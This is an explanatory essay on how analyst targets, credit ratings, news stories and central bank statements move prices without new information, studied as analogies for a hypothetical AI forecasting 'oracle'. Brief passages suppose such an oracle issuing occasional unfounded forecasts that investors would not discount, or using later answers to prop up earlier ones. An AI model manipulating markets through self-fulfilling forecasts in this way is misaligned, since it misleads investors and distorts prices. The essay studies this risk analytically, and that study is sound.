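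Loudis (2024), in *Stock Price Reactions to the Information and Bias in Analyst-Expected Returns*, comes closer to isolating influence. He took the return implied by each price target (the gain an investor would make if the share reached the target) and used a statistical method to split it into an information component and a bias component. Since the bias component contains no true information about the company, any reaction to it is an influence effect.

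Loudis estimated that prices reacted to bias about 15% as strongly as to information in the month of the announcement. The reaction to information was permanent, and prices kept moving in the same direction for up to 12 months. The reaction to bias reversed after about three months. Loudis also estimated that bias distorts prices only about a third as much as earlier research had implied.

If this ratio also applies to the slopes of 0.16 and 0.25 that Asquith and colleagues found for all reports, the slope for an unfounded change in a target would be between 0.02 and 0.04. An unfounded $10 increase in a target would then raise the share price by 20 to 40 cents. This estimate is rough because it combines different methods and assumes that the earlier slopes mostly reflect information. The reversal of the price effect matters as much as its size, because little of the effect would remain at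 the end of a target's 12 months, while enough would remain next Friday to help a forecast for that day come true.

Investors can allow for an analyst's bias because much of it is familiar. Asquith and colleagues found that analysts forecast an average gain of 37% even in reports that only repeated an old rating, and investors who see such figures every year learn to discount them. A statistical method can also detect only bias that follows a pattern, which is the kind investors are most likely to discount. But an oracle with a good record might issue an unfounded forecast only occasionally, without a pattern that investors could learn. They would then have no reason to discount it, and the price would at first respond as it does to forecasts they believe, with a slope closer to 0.16 or 0.25 than to 0.02.

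## Credit ratings and reports that move prices without new facts

Analysts seldom change a forecast without a reason related to the company, so Loudis had to use statistics to separate bias from information. Credit ratings offer a more direct test because the rating agency Moody's changed many ratings at once in 1982, and again in 2010, although nothing had happened to the borrowers. News reports sometimes offer another test, when a story moves a share price even though everything in it is old or untrue.

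### Ordinary rating changes

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, expressed as a grade. Moody's scale runs from Aaa for the safest borrowers down through Aa, A and Baa to riskier grades, and each step is called a notch. When investors think a bond has become riskier, they pay less for it, which raises its yield, the annual return a buyer earns if the borrower pays in full. Economists measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

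Event studies find that share and bond prices fall after downgrades, but share prices hardly move after upgrades. The evidence on how bond prices respond to upgrades is mixed. Economists have several explanations for this asymmetry. Rating agencies may look harder for bad news because they get more blame for missing a default than for missing a recovery. Companies announce their own good news promptly, so investors have often reacted to it before the upgrade. And some investors have to sell a bond when its rating falls below a certain grade, but nobody has to buy one when its rating rises.

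Forced sales would be an influence effect, since they follow a downgrade whether or not it is justified. But an event study of ordinary downgrades can't isolate them, because agencies, like analysts, often act on news that investors are also reacting to.

### The finer scale of 1982

On April 26, 1982, Moody's split its broad grades into narrower ones, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) uses the change as a natural experiment, because no borrower's risk had changed, Moody's gave no warning, and all the bonds received their new grades at the same time.

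When the new grade was better than investors had expected, the company's debt gained value and its shares lost value. The reverse happened when the grade was worse than expected. The combined value of the debt and shares did not change.

Shares can fall when a rating agency calls a company safer, because lower risk can shift value from shareholders to lenders. Suppose a company owes $80 million, and its assets will be worth either $60 million or $140 million next year, with equal probability. Lenders will receive $60 million or $80 million, an average of $70 million. Shareholders will receive nothing or $60 million, an average of $30 million. If investors come to believe that the assets will be worth either $70 million or $130 million, the average for lenders rises to $75 million and the average for shareholders falls to $25 million, although the assets are still worth $100 million on average.

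This pattern is good evidence that the new grades changed investors' view of risk, because general optimism would have raised the share prices too. Option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share price to swing, also moved in the direction expected if investors' view of risk had changed. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, found a significant change in the yields of bonds that received lower grades.

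*Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (Tang, 2009) found that after the refinement, borrowing costs fell further for companies with better grades than for those with worse grades, even though market yields had already partly predicted the grades. The companies with better grades also issued more debt, invested more and grew faster. Because Tang compared the two groups with each other, these differences could come from gains in one group, losses in the other, or both.

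The 1982 results still don't separate the influence of the ratings from the information they conveyed. Moody's analysts presumably had views about which A-rated companies were strongest, and the finer scale let them publish those views. If the views were well founded, investors learned something true about the companies.

### The new municipal scale of 2010

The rating changes of 2010 gave investors much less new information. Moody's had long used a separate scale for municipal bonds, which are issued by American states, cities, school districts and similar bodies. A municipal grade measured how likely the borrower was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default, while grades for companies and countries measured the losses that lenders should expect. A city could therefore have a lower grade than an equally safe company.

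In April and May 2010, Moody's moved municipal bonds to its global rating scale. *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015) describes upgrades of up to three notches in a recalibration that covered bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion. According to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, the ratings of more than 18,000 municipal entities rose. Moody's said the change did not mean any borrower had become safer. Borrowers whose ratings already matched the global scale kept them, so they form a comparison group.

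*Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) found that investors responded to upgrades even without new facts. The paper studied municipal bonds partly because most investors in that market are individuals, who don't face the rules that make insurers and banks care about ratings. It compared the change in yields on upgraded bonds with the change on other bonds over the same dates (Houben, 2019, Digest summary). Yields fell most on the bonds with the largest upgrades, and ratings mattered most where investors had little other information. Upgraded bonds didn't become easier to trade, so better liquidity can't explain the result.

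Before studying the effects on local economies, Adelino and colleagues checked the experiment against the ratings of Standard & Poor's, a rival agency that used one scale for all borrowers and so had no reason to recalibrate. If the upgraded borrowers had really become safer, Standard & Poor's ratings should have reflected that, but its ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly after Moody's made the change.

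The results below come from the 2015 draft of their paper. The first four rows compare individual bond issues. The rest compare a county where every borrower received an upgrade with one where none did.

| Outcome | Upgraded borrowers or counties, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Moody's rating | 0.51 notches higher |
| Standard & Poor's rating | no clear difference |
| Size of each bond issue | 11% larger |
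| Yield on new bonds | 10 basis points lower |
| County's total bond issues | 22% larger |
| County's average yield on new bonds | 32 to 42 basis points lower |
| Local government employment | about 6% higher |
| Private employment | about 3% higher |
| Total wages and salaries | about 10% higher |

The 10-basis-point estimate of the effect on yields is the most trustworthy, because it compares each borrower's new bonds with its own earlier ones. It is equivalent to about 20 basis points per notch. New bonds in the sample yielded 2.8% on average, so an upgraded borrower's interest rate fell by about one twenty-eighth. The county estimate is three to four times as large, perhaps because the mix of borrowers issuing bonds in a county changes from year to year.

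The effects on jobs and wages look implausibly large. If employment rose by 3% to 6% while total wages rose by 10%, average pay must have risen by at least 4% relative to other counties, soon after a deep recession. Lower interest bills can't account for much of this. American municipal debt equaled about a quarter of GDP, so cutting the rate on all of it by 40 basis points would have saved only 0.1% of GDP a year. Almost all the extra income would have to come from extra borrowing and how the borrowers used it. When the researchers compared upgraded municipalities only with others that Moody's rated, the effect on private employment shrank to about 1%.

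The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effects than for their size. The two groups of counties followed similar paths for two years before the recalibration and diverged in the year it happened. Government employment in the other counties later partly caught up. In the published version of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) estimate that each dollar of additional spending raised local income by $1.90.

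### Influence or old information

Cornaggia and colleagues took the reaction as a sign that investors still use ratings to judge credit risk. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* instead attributes it to fixation on the ratings themselves. Moody's had officially discussed the recalibration as early as 2002, and for most bonds the new grade followed from a formula that Moody's published before applying it. An investor who had read the formula would have learned little on the day of the upgrade.

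The second reading is closer to the facts, but the two readings differ less than they seem to. Many individual investors had probably never seen the formula, and some may have believed that an A-rated city was as risky as an A-rated company. For them, the upgrade corrected a mistake. This would be an information effect in the sense used so far, though an unusual one, because the information had been public for years.

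Kriz and Xiao (2017) seem to contradict both in *The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads*. They found that the gap between municipal and risk-free yields rose by about 15 basis points in the Aaa, Aa and A categories after the recalibration. But the recalibration changed which bonds were in each category. Suppose Aa bonds yield 3.0% and an equal number of A bonds yield 3.5%. If Moody's moves all the A bonds into the Aa category and their yields fall to 3.3%, the average for Aa bonds rises to 3.15%, although no bond's yield has risen. This kind of reshuffling could account for the whole 15 basis points, so the finding doesn't refute the bond-by-bond comparisons.

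However, a rating is a forecast of default or loss, not of a yield, and none of these studies measured whether the upgrades changed the number of defaults. The upgrades could have raised or lowered it. A lower interest rate makes a given debt easier to repay, which would make the better grade self-fulfilling. But upgraded borrowers also borrowed more. By the estimates for individual issues, a city that would have borrowed $100 million at 2.8% borrowed $111 million at 2.7%, and its annual interest rose from $2.8 million to about $3.0 million. Unless the extra borrowing raised tax revenue, the upgrade slightly weakened the city's finances. So although the rating clearly influenced prices and behaviour, even the sign of the response slope is uncertain here.

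Moody's municipal upgrades may also have influenced votes. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?*, found that incumbent parties gained vote share after the upgrades. The extra spending that followed could explain this, or voters may have taken the higher rating as praise for their local government. Because Moody's was forecasting defaults rather than elections, a scoring rule for its forecasts would not have measured this effect.

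### When a rating has force without belief

An investor who considers a downgrade mistaken may still have to act on it. Regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Pension funds and other institutions often have mandates that forbid holding bonds below investment grade, which on Moody's scale means below Baa3. If a bond drops one grade from Baa3, these investors may have to sell it even if none of them believes the borrower has become riskier.

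Loan contracts can give ratings similar force. A rating trigger is a clause that obliges a borrower to provide collateral, pay more interest or repay early if its rating falls below a set grade. Suppose a company has $100 million of debt, $10 million in cash and a rating just above the limit. If a downgrade only made investors more cautious and raised the company's interest rate by 20 basis points, the company could easily pay the extra $200,000 a year. If a trigger requires $30 million of collateral within days, the same downgrade may bankrupt it. The agency's forecast of trouble would then come true even if every lender thought it was wrong.

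The rule and the trigger take effect abruptly, when a rating crosses a limit. A fall from A1 to A2 may have no effect, while a fall of one notch at the limit has a very large one. An estimate of the response based only on downgrades far from the limit would miss this. Investors may also react before a borrower reaches the limit. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that any change in a rating makes a future forced sale more or less likely, so it can alter demand for a bond even if nobody changes their opinion of the borrower. This could explain part of the reaction to the finer scale of 1982.

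Rules alone can change a borrower's costs. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Kisgen and Strahan studied what happened when American regulators added an agency to the list of those whose ratings count for regulation. The agency's existing ratings gained legal consequences, and yields fell by 39 basis points on the bonds of companies that it rated more highly than its rivals did.

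Bernstein and colleagues studied the opposite case, ratings that had no legal consequences because no law, mandate or contract referred to them. In April 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the railroad bonds listed in New York. He based his grades largely on accounts that investors could already buy, some of them in his own earlier manuals. The researchers compared bonds that Moody had graded lower than their yields implied with bonds that had the same grade but whose yields had not implied a higher one.

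Yields on the first group rose steadily after publication, by 14 to 26 basis points relative to the second group, or about 3% to 5% of the average yield. Companies with leading investment bankers on their boards saw little change, perhaps because investors already trusted them. Within a few months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds that had the same grade but different yields, and advising readers to trade on the differences. So even an investor who disagreed with Moody could have had a reason to sell an expensive bond, because other readers of the tables were likely to sell it.

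Bernstein and colleagues conclude that simple grades helped less informed investors, but they note that a rater can move markets and later prove wrong. Their result shows that a trusted judgement of public facts can change prices by itself, and that the effect was modest when no rule depended on the rating. In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, issued principles to make laws and market practices rely less on ratings, according to the encyclopedia article *Moody's Ratings*. An oracle would raise the same concern if lenders began to write contracts in which interest rates rose whenever its default forecast passed 5%. The forecast would then have a rating's power over the borrower, even if readers doubted it.

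### An old story about a cancer treatment

Credit ratings at least contain someone's judgement of the facts, but a news report can move prices without adding even that. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York Times* published a front-page article on two drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small biotechnology company developing the drugs, had closed at about $12 on Friday. They reached $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81. According to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), the shares gained 330% that day, adding $509 million to the company's market value.

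The findings were more than five months old. *Nature* had published them in November 1997, and the New York Times had already covered them less prominently. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* reported that the share price had risen 28%, to $15.25, in response to the *Nature* paper. The new rise was more than ten times as large, and in the same article EntreMed's chief financial officer attributed it to the publicity, not to any scientific finding.

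In a 2001 study of the episode, the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev found that the shares also closed above $30 in each of the following three weeks. The shares had lost much of Monday's gain, but their price was still about two and a half times its level before the article. Shares in other biotechnology companies rose too. Huberman and Regev concluded that enthusiastic public attention can raise prices permanently without any new information.

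This is the largest price move discussed so far, and it has at least two possible explanations. Investors may have overreacted to a hopeful article. Or they may have underreacted in November, when few of them read *Nature*, in which case the article helped correct the price. The share price alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The article was also accurate about the mice, and the drugs still mattered to the company's future. The case therefore shows how attention to a true story can affect a price, which is not quite the same as showing how a false forecast could.

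### A bankruptcy from six years before

In 2008, an old article about United Airlines became false news by accident. The *Chicago Tribune* had reported that the airline's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. On Sunday, September 7, 2008, the article appeared, apparently without a date, in a list of popular business stories on a Florida newspaper's website, where a Google program found it and added it to Google News. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next.

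At about 10:53 on Monday morning, an employee of a financial information firm who was searching for recent bankruptcies sent a summary of the article to Bloomberg's service for traders. The shares were trading at $11.85, down from $12.30 at Friday's close. They began to plunge at 10:57 and hit $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close. The price had recovered to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg reported the airline's denial at 11:16 and published a correction at 11:29. A careful reader could have spotted the error sooner, because the article gave the share price as 97 cents.

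When trading resumed at 12:30, anyone could find out that the story was six years old. Yet the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day, and fell as low as $9.12 on Thursday. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without the story, using a version of the market model that also allowed for the returns on airline shares and the price of oil. The actual price averaged 19% below their estimate for the rest of that week. It didn't match the estimate until September 16, the seventh trading session counting the day of the story, and then stayed close to it for the next week.

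Because the correction cancelled the original story, no information was left to justify a lower price. The remaining price gap is the closest these data come to showing the effect of influence alone. The researchers tested whether the gap arose because the shares had become harder to trade, because investors had lost confidence in the quality of news about the airline, or because the airline had ties to a troubled banking industry, but the evidence supported none of these explanations.

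The duration of the effect is less certain than its initial size. The model's noise for this share is about 6% a day, or about 13% over five days. The price was more than two standard deviations below the estimate through Wednesday, but only about one below it by Friday. This was also the last week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when ordinary relations between prices were under strain. The effect over the first three days is well established. The slow recovery after that is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a single share in an unusual week.

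The episode still shows that a prompt, public correction doesn't restore a price at once. The false story lowered United's share price for about a week, but United did not file for bankruptcy again that day, and its parent company completed a merger with Continental Airlines two years later. If an oracle had falsely reported a bankruptcy that Monday and forecast a lower share price by Friday, its price forecast would have come true, but its bankruptcy report would have remained false.

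The fall spread to four other large American airlines, whose shares dropped by between 26% and 32% at their lowest points and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. At the bottom, the five companies had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value. United accounted for only $1.2 billion of this, so a study of only the company named in the forecast would have missed about two-thirds of the losses. Traders apparently treated a bankruptcy at one airline as bad news for the others, although it might have helped them. The other four airlines' share prices also took days to recover.

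### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research gave traders nothing that anyone could correct in this way. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, it published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if in June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* noted that the essay described itself as a "scenario, not a prediction". But Citrini had become the top finance publication on Substack after making good early calls on AI and weight-loss drugs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

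On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%, and IBM fell 13%. American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all of which the essay had named, also fell, as did Visa, Mastercard and several delivery and ride-hailing companies.

Part of the loss reversed within a day. The table uses the price moves from Rennison (2026), *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, except for IBM on Monday, where it uses City AM's more exact figure. The last column is calculated from the other two.

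| | Monday | Tuesday | Part of Monday's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1% | +0.8% | about four-fifths |
| Expedia | −7% | +5% | about two-thirds |
| IBM | −13.2% | +3% | about a fifth |
| Datadog | more than −10% | +1.5% | less than a seventh |

The essay may not account for all of Monday's losses, because two other pieces of news reached the market at about the same time. President Trump was imposing new global tariffs under a different law to replace ones that had recently been invalidated. And on Monday, the AI company Anthropic released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use widely. IBM sells the large computers that run much of that code, and City AM linked the fall in IBM's shares, their worst in a day since 2000, to Anthropic's announcement.

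An event study can't separate these causes. If the essay lowered the whole market by 1%, that fall would count as normal in the market model, and only extra falls in particular shares would show up. But Citrini had chosen companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and Anthropic's announcement would have hurt many of them even if nobody had read the essay. A shorter window wouldn't help much, because the essay came out on a Sunday and investors couldn't act on it, or on the weekend's other news, until trading opened on Monday.

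The rebounds weakly suggest which cause mattered for which company. IBM recovered little on Tuesday, which fits a fall caused by Anthropic's tool, since the tool was still on the market. Expedia, a travel company with no obvious connection to COBOL, recovered most of its loss, as we would expect if Monday's fall was mainly a scare. Datadog fits this pattern less well because it has little to do with old bank software and hardly recovered, though Anthropic's earlier coding tools had been hurting software shares for weeks. Three companies that a journalist picked for their large moves are not enough evidence to settle the question. Individual shares were also unusually volatile at the time. Rennison cites Barclays analysts who found that the average share had moved nearly seven times as much as the index over the previous six weeks.

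Nobody could show in February 2026 that a story about 2028 was false, so critics could answer the essay only with arguments. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied later that week that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and that shortages of computing power would slow the replacement of workers. United Airlines, by contrast, had needed only to say that it was not bankrupt. An oracle's long-range forecast would be as hard to refute as the essay until the forecast date arrived.

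## Central bank statements as forecasts and as promises

Central banks also publish forecasts that look years ahead, and their statements can change the price of almost every asset at once. But they are an imperfect analogy for an AI oracle, because a central bank can act to make its own forecast come true.

In the line y = m + bx, an oracle chooses only x, the published forecast. A central bank also has some control over m, because it sets a short-term interest rate that affects how much people borrow and spend. If it forecasts inflation of 2% and later sees inflation heading for 1.5%, it can cut the rate to push inflation back up. People who believe the forecast may therefore be trusting the bank's foresight, its willingness to act, or both. An oracle has no such policy tool, although it might use later answers to support its earlier forecasts.

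### Why the words reach so many prices

A central bank's interest rate matters to everyone who borrows or lends, whereas an analyst's report is about one company. The yield on a ten-year government bond is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the ten years, plus a premium for risk. Suppose they expect 3% throughout, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) then hints that the rate will be 4% for the first two years. The expected average rises to 3.2%, and the yield rises with it, even though the Fed hasn't changed its rate yet. Mortgage rates, companies' borrowing costs and share prices also adjust, because lenders and investors compare other investments with safe government bonds.

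On January 28, 2004, the committee that sets the Fed's main interest rate left it unchanged, as traders had expected, but changed its statement. It had been saying that it could keep rates low for "a considerable period", and now it said only that it could be "patient" about raising them. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) reports that in the surrounding half hour, the two-year yield rose by 20 basis points and the five-year yield by 25, the largest moves around any of the committee's announcements in 14 years of data. A rise of 25 basis points lowers the price of a five-year bond by about 1%. That is less than the 2% by which an analyst's upgrade can move a share, but it applied to a market worth trillions of dollars.

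To find out whether this was typical, the researchers studied 138 announcements between 1990 and 2004. The prices of futures contracts that pay out according to later interest rates reflect what traders expect, so the researchers measured each surprise by how much those prices changed in the half hour around the announcement. The surprise can go in the opposite direction from the decision. In June 2003 the Fed cut its rate by a quarter of a point, but many traders had hoped for half a point, so the futures moved as if it had tightened policy by 13 basis points.

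They then split each surprise into two parts. The target surprise is the unexpected change in the current rate. The path surprise is the change in traders' rate expectations for the coming year that the target surprise doesn't explain, and it comes mostly from the Fed's words. It averaged about 11 basis points when the committee issued a statement and 4 when it didn't, and nine of the ten largest path surprises came with a statement.

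The table shows how prices respond to each kind of surprise when it raises the interest rate traders expect a year ahead by 0.55 percentage points.

| | Target surprise | Path surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year yield | +0.48 points | +0.41 points |
| Five-year yield | +0.28 points | +0.37 points |
| Ten-year yield | +0.13 points | +0.28 points |
| S&P 500 | −4.3% | −1.0% (no clear effect) |

Together the two surprises accounted for 80% of the variation in five-year yields during these half hours and 74% in ten-year yields. The path surprise accounted for about three-quarters of the explained variation in five-year yields and nine-tenths in ten-year yields. So the statement affected long-term borrowing costs much more than the rate decision did.

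Gürkaynak and colleagues warn against concluding that the Fed's statements move markets by themselves. Traders react to a statement because they expect the Fed to act on it, so the effect of the action arrives early. If the Fed regularly hinted at increases and then didn't make them, traders would presumably stop reacting. The nine-tenths figure is therefore weak evidence of how far yields would move if a forecaster with no control over interest rates published the same statement.

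The weak response of share prices is harder to explain. Shares are long-lived assets, so a statement that raises long-term yields should lower their prices more than it does. Investors may also read such a statement as good news about the economy and expect higher profits, which would offset part of the fall.

### Forecasts of policy and promises about policy

How investors should read a central bank's statement depends on whether it is a forecast or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of forward guidance, or public statements about future policy. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, only forecasts what the bank will do. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the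 Sirens.

The same statement can have opposite effects depending on whether people take it as a forecast or a promise. Suppose a central bank has already cut its interest rate to zero in a deep recession, and announces that it expects to keep the rate there for three years. As a forecast, this implies that the economy will be weak for three years, and firms that believe it may cancel their plans to expand. As a promise, it means that borrowing will stay cheap even if the economy recovers sooner, so firms may expand now.

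Unlike a forecast, a promise also has the weakness that the bank may later want to break it. Say the recovery comes in the second year and inflation reaches 3%. The bank would normally raise its rate then, and the promise has value only if it holds back. In a draft of their paper, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, Campbell and colleagues point out that circumstances will tempt the Fed to break such promises because it prefers its usual policy. Investors who foresee the temptation will discount the promise from the start.

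The record of the Fed's guidance after the 2008 financial crisis is mixed. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimate that the economy would have done better in the first few years if the Fed had followed its normal rule. From late 2011, after the Fed began to attach dates to its guidance, its promises appear to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to the target. Both estimates compare what happened with a simulated alternative, so they depend on the model.

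An oracle as defined here can give only Delphic guidance, which is a forecast and not a promise. The distinction would be less clear if the oracle's owner could act on its forecasts. If a finance ministry ran the oracle, for example, readers might reasonably wonder whether a forecast of lower taxes was a prediction or an announcement.

### Whether markets learn about the economy from the Fed

Delphic guidance is the closer model for an oracle, so it matters whether people change their view of the economy when the Fed speaks. Economists disagree about whether they do.

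*High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013, last revised 2018) argues that people revise their own forecasts of the economy in response to the Fed's announcements. It compares the surprises in those announcements with the Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasters of the American economy. After an unexpected tightening, the forecasters expected more growth, although standard theory says that tightening slows the economy. A surprise of one percentage point went with an upward revision of 1.01 points in forecast growth over the next year, with a standard error of 0.32. Typical surprises are only about 0.05 points, so the typical revision was also tiny.

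Nakamura and Steinsson argue that people infer from a surprise rate increase that the Fed thinks the economy is stronger than they had realised. The Fed has almost no private data, but it employs a large staff of economists to interpret the data that everyone sees. Nakamura and Steinsson compare it to the Merrill Lynch analyst whose report preceded the fall in Countrywide's shares. They argue that if one analyst can change the market's view of a mortgage lender, the Fed can plausibly change the market's view of the economy.

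They then built a model to estimate how much of the market's reaction works this way. In the model, interest rates can rise after an announcement because people expect tighter policy, or because they think a stronger economy will need higher rates anyway. They estimated that the second reason accounts for about two-thirds of the movement in inflation-adjusted rates.

If that estimate were right, a forecaster with no secret information could substantially change what a country's investors expect. But that wouldn't show that the forecast changes the future by the same amount. Nakamura and Steinsson note that much of what the Fed reveals would have come out eventually from other sources, so the announcement causes only the effects of people learning it sooner. They also say the surprises are too small, compared with everything else that affects the economy, for anyone to measure their effect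 on later output directly.

In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, Bauer and Swanson (2023) argue that the forecasters were responding to economic data that the Fed had also read, not to the Fed's announcement. The Blue Chip survey takes place in the first days of each month, and the Fed's announcement comes on the 17th on average. In between, the government usually publishes its employment report, along with figures on prices, retail and manufacturing.

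A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a researcher. On January 3, forecasters expect growth of 2.0%. Two days later, they raise their forecast to 2.3% after a strong employment report, but no survey records the change. On January 17, the Fed responds to the same report by raising its rate more than traders had expected, and forecasters lower their forecast to 2.25% because borrowing will cost more. The February survey shows a rise of 0.25 points, so a researcher could conclude that the Fed's decision made forecasters more optimistic, when it actually lowered their forecast by 0.05 points.

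Researchers can separate the two explanations by controlling for public news. Forecasts should then still rise after a surprise tightening if people learn about the economy from the Fed, but not if everyone was reacting to the news. Bauer and Swanson did this for 217 announcements between 1990 and 2019.

| Revision in forecast growth per one-point surprise tightening | Estimate | Standard error |
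|---|---|---|
| Ignoring public news | +0.33 points | 0.30 |
| Allowing for public news | −0.59 points | 0.26 |

The estimate's sign reverses and matches the one standard theory predicts. The first estimate is weaker than Nakamura and Steinsson's because it covers more years and includes the Fed's unscheduled announcements. When Bauer and Swanson used the original sample, they reproduced the original result.

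This explanation works only if the news predicts the Fed's surprises, even though traders had already seen that news. The news did predict them, accounting for 20% of their variation. Bauer and Swanson infer that traders kept underestimating how strongly the Fed would respond to the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson had warned that such predictability is hard to establish, because researchers who try enough variables will by chance find some that seem to predict the surprises.

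In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson also wrote to the chief economists of all 52 firms in the survey to ask how Fed announcements affect their forecasts, and 36 replied. Eighteen said they lower their growth forecast when the Fed's rate decision is unexpectedly tight, 13 said they leave it unchanged, and 5 said it depends. None said they raise it. The Fed also publishes its policymakers' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. Of the 34 economists who said whether they revise their own forecasts in response, 24 said they don't, and one respondent described the Fed's forecasting ability as "pretty poor".

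Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that people who sell forecasts may not like to admit copying someone else's. Records of what forecasters did would be better evidence, and there is one good set. Macroeconomic Advisers, which has twice won the survey's award for accuracy, updates an estimate of growth almost daily. Between 2002 and the time of the study, it never revised the estimate in response to a Fed announcement. But the estimate covers only the current quarter and the next, so the Fed's view of the longer outlook would make little difference to it.

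Bauer and Swanson's test on share prices is less persuasive. If some tightenings carried good news about the economy, shares should have fallen less after those than after others. They took the ten announcements that contributed most to the original finding. Share prices fell by 8.0% per point of surprise after those ten and by 7.1% after the rest. An information effect would produce the opposite pattern, but each figure has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. They also found that the Fed's internal forecasts and the survey average were about equally accurate, so forecasters would have had little to gain by following the Fed.

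The dispute remains open. Jarocinski and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, allow for both explanations. They sort the surprises partly by whether interest rates and share prices moved together, which suggests news about the economy, and partly by whether earlier public news predicted them. They still find a clear information component, and they find that the Fed's response to news matters in daily data but has little effect in monthly data.

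*A Model of Fed Information Effect* (Ai and Hu, 2025) shows why that sorting might not be conclusive. In the model, the Fed knows nothing about the economy that investors don't, but investors are unsure of its long-run aims and learn about them from what it does. A surprise rate increase can then raise share prices and growth forecasts together, as if investors had learned about the economy from the Fed, when they have actually learned about its aims.

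Bauer and Swanson have the stronger case on the survey evidence, and the two-thirds estimate now looks much too high for professional forecasters. Bauer and Swanson don't claim the effect is zero, and they studied only the committee's announcements, not speeches or press conferences. Their results also concern readers who consider themselves as good at forecasting as the Fed is. People who believed a forecaster was much better than they were would have more reason to follow its forecasts.

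### Published projections of interest rates

Some central banks go further than hints and publish numerical forecasts of their own interest rates. New Zealand began in 1997, Norway in 2005 and Sweden in 2007. These banks are forecasting their own decisions, so one might expect readers to adopt their published numbers if they adopt any.

Jain and Sutherland compared 23 countries in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?* and found that publishing these projections made private forecasters neither more accurate nor more likely to agree with one another. Forward guidance in general, however, tended to reduce both disagreement and error in interest rate forecasts. It had less effect on forecasts of the wider economy, which central banks influence but don't control.

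This fits the idea that readers give a central bank most weight on matters it controls, but it does not prove that the projections have no influence. If three forecasters expect rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, and a published projection leads each to add half a point, they disagree as much as before, so a study of disagreement would miss the change.

Daly (2026), in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, reported that in June 2026 the Fed dropped forward guidance from its first statement under its new chair, and expected more volatility for companies as a result. ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026) gave a similar warning. If the Fed continues to omit guidance for long enough, economists could compare how yields behave with and without it, although any difference could also come from policy changes under the new chair.

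### The pledge of July 2012

One of the most powerful central bank statements of recent decades was a promise, and prices moved before the bank had spent anything on it. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy and Spain might default or leave the euro, and demanded high yields to lend to their governments. On July 26, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to save the euro. Over the following weeks, the ECB set out a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions, under which it could buy the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions.

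*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) measures the effect of the announcements using price movements around them. Two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points in Italy and Spain and didn't change in Germany or France. A general improvement in mood about Europe would probably have affected all four countries. The result also held when Altavilla and colleagues controlled for other economic and financial news released at the time.

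A two-point fall in yields is twenty times the fall when Moody's upgraded American municipal bonds in 2010, though those bonds were never in a comparable panic. Yet Central Banking's *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits* still described the programme as unused when the study appeared in 2014.

Suppose, for illustration, that investors see a 10% chance that Italy will leave the euro within two years, and that they would lose 40% of their money if it did. Their expected loss is 4% over two years, so they ask for about 2 percentage points of extra yield a year. If the pledge convinces them that Italy will stay, the extra yield disappears, even though Italy's budget and economy have not changed. The actual risk then falls too, because a government that borrows at lower rates is less likely to default.

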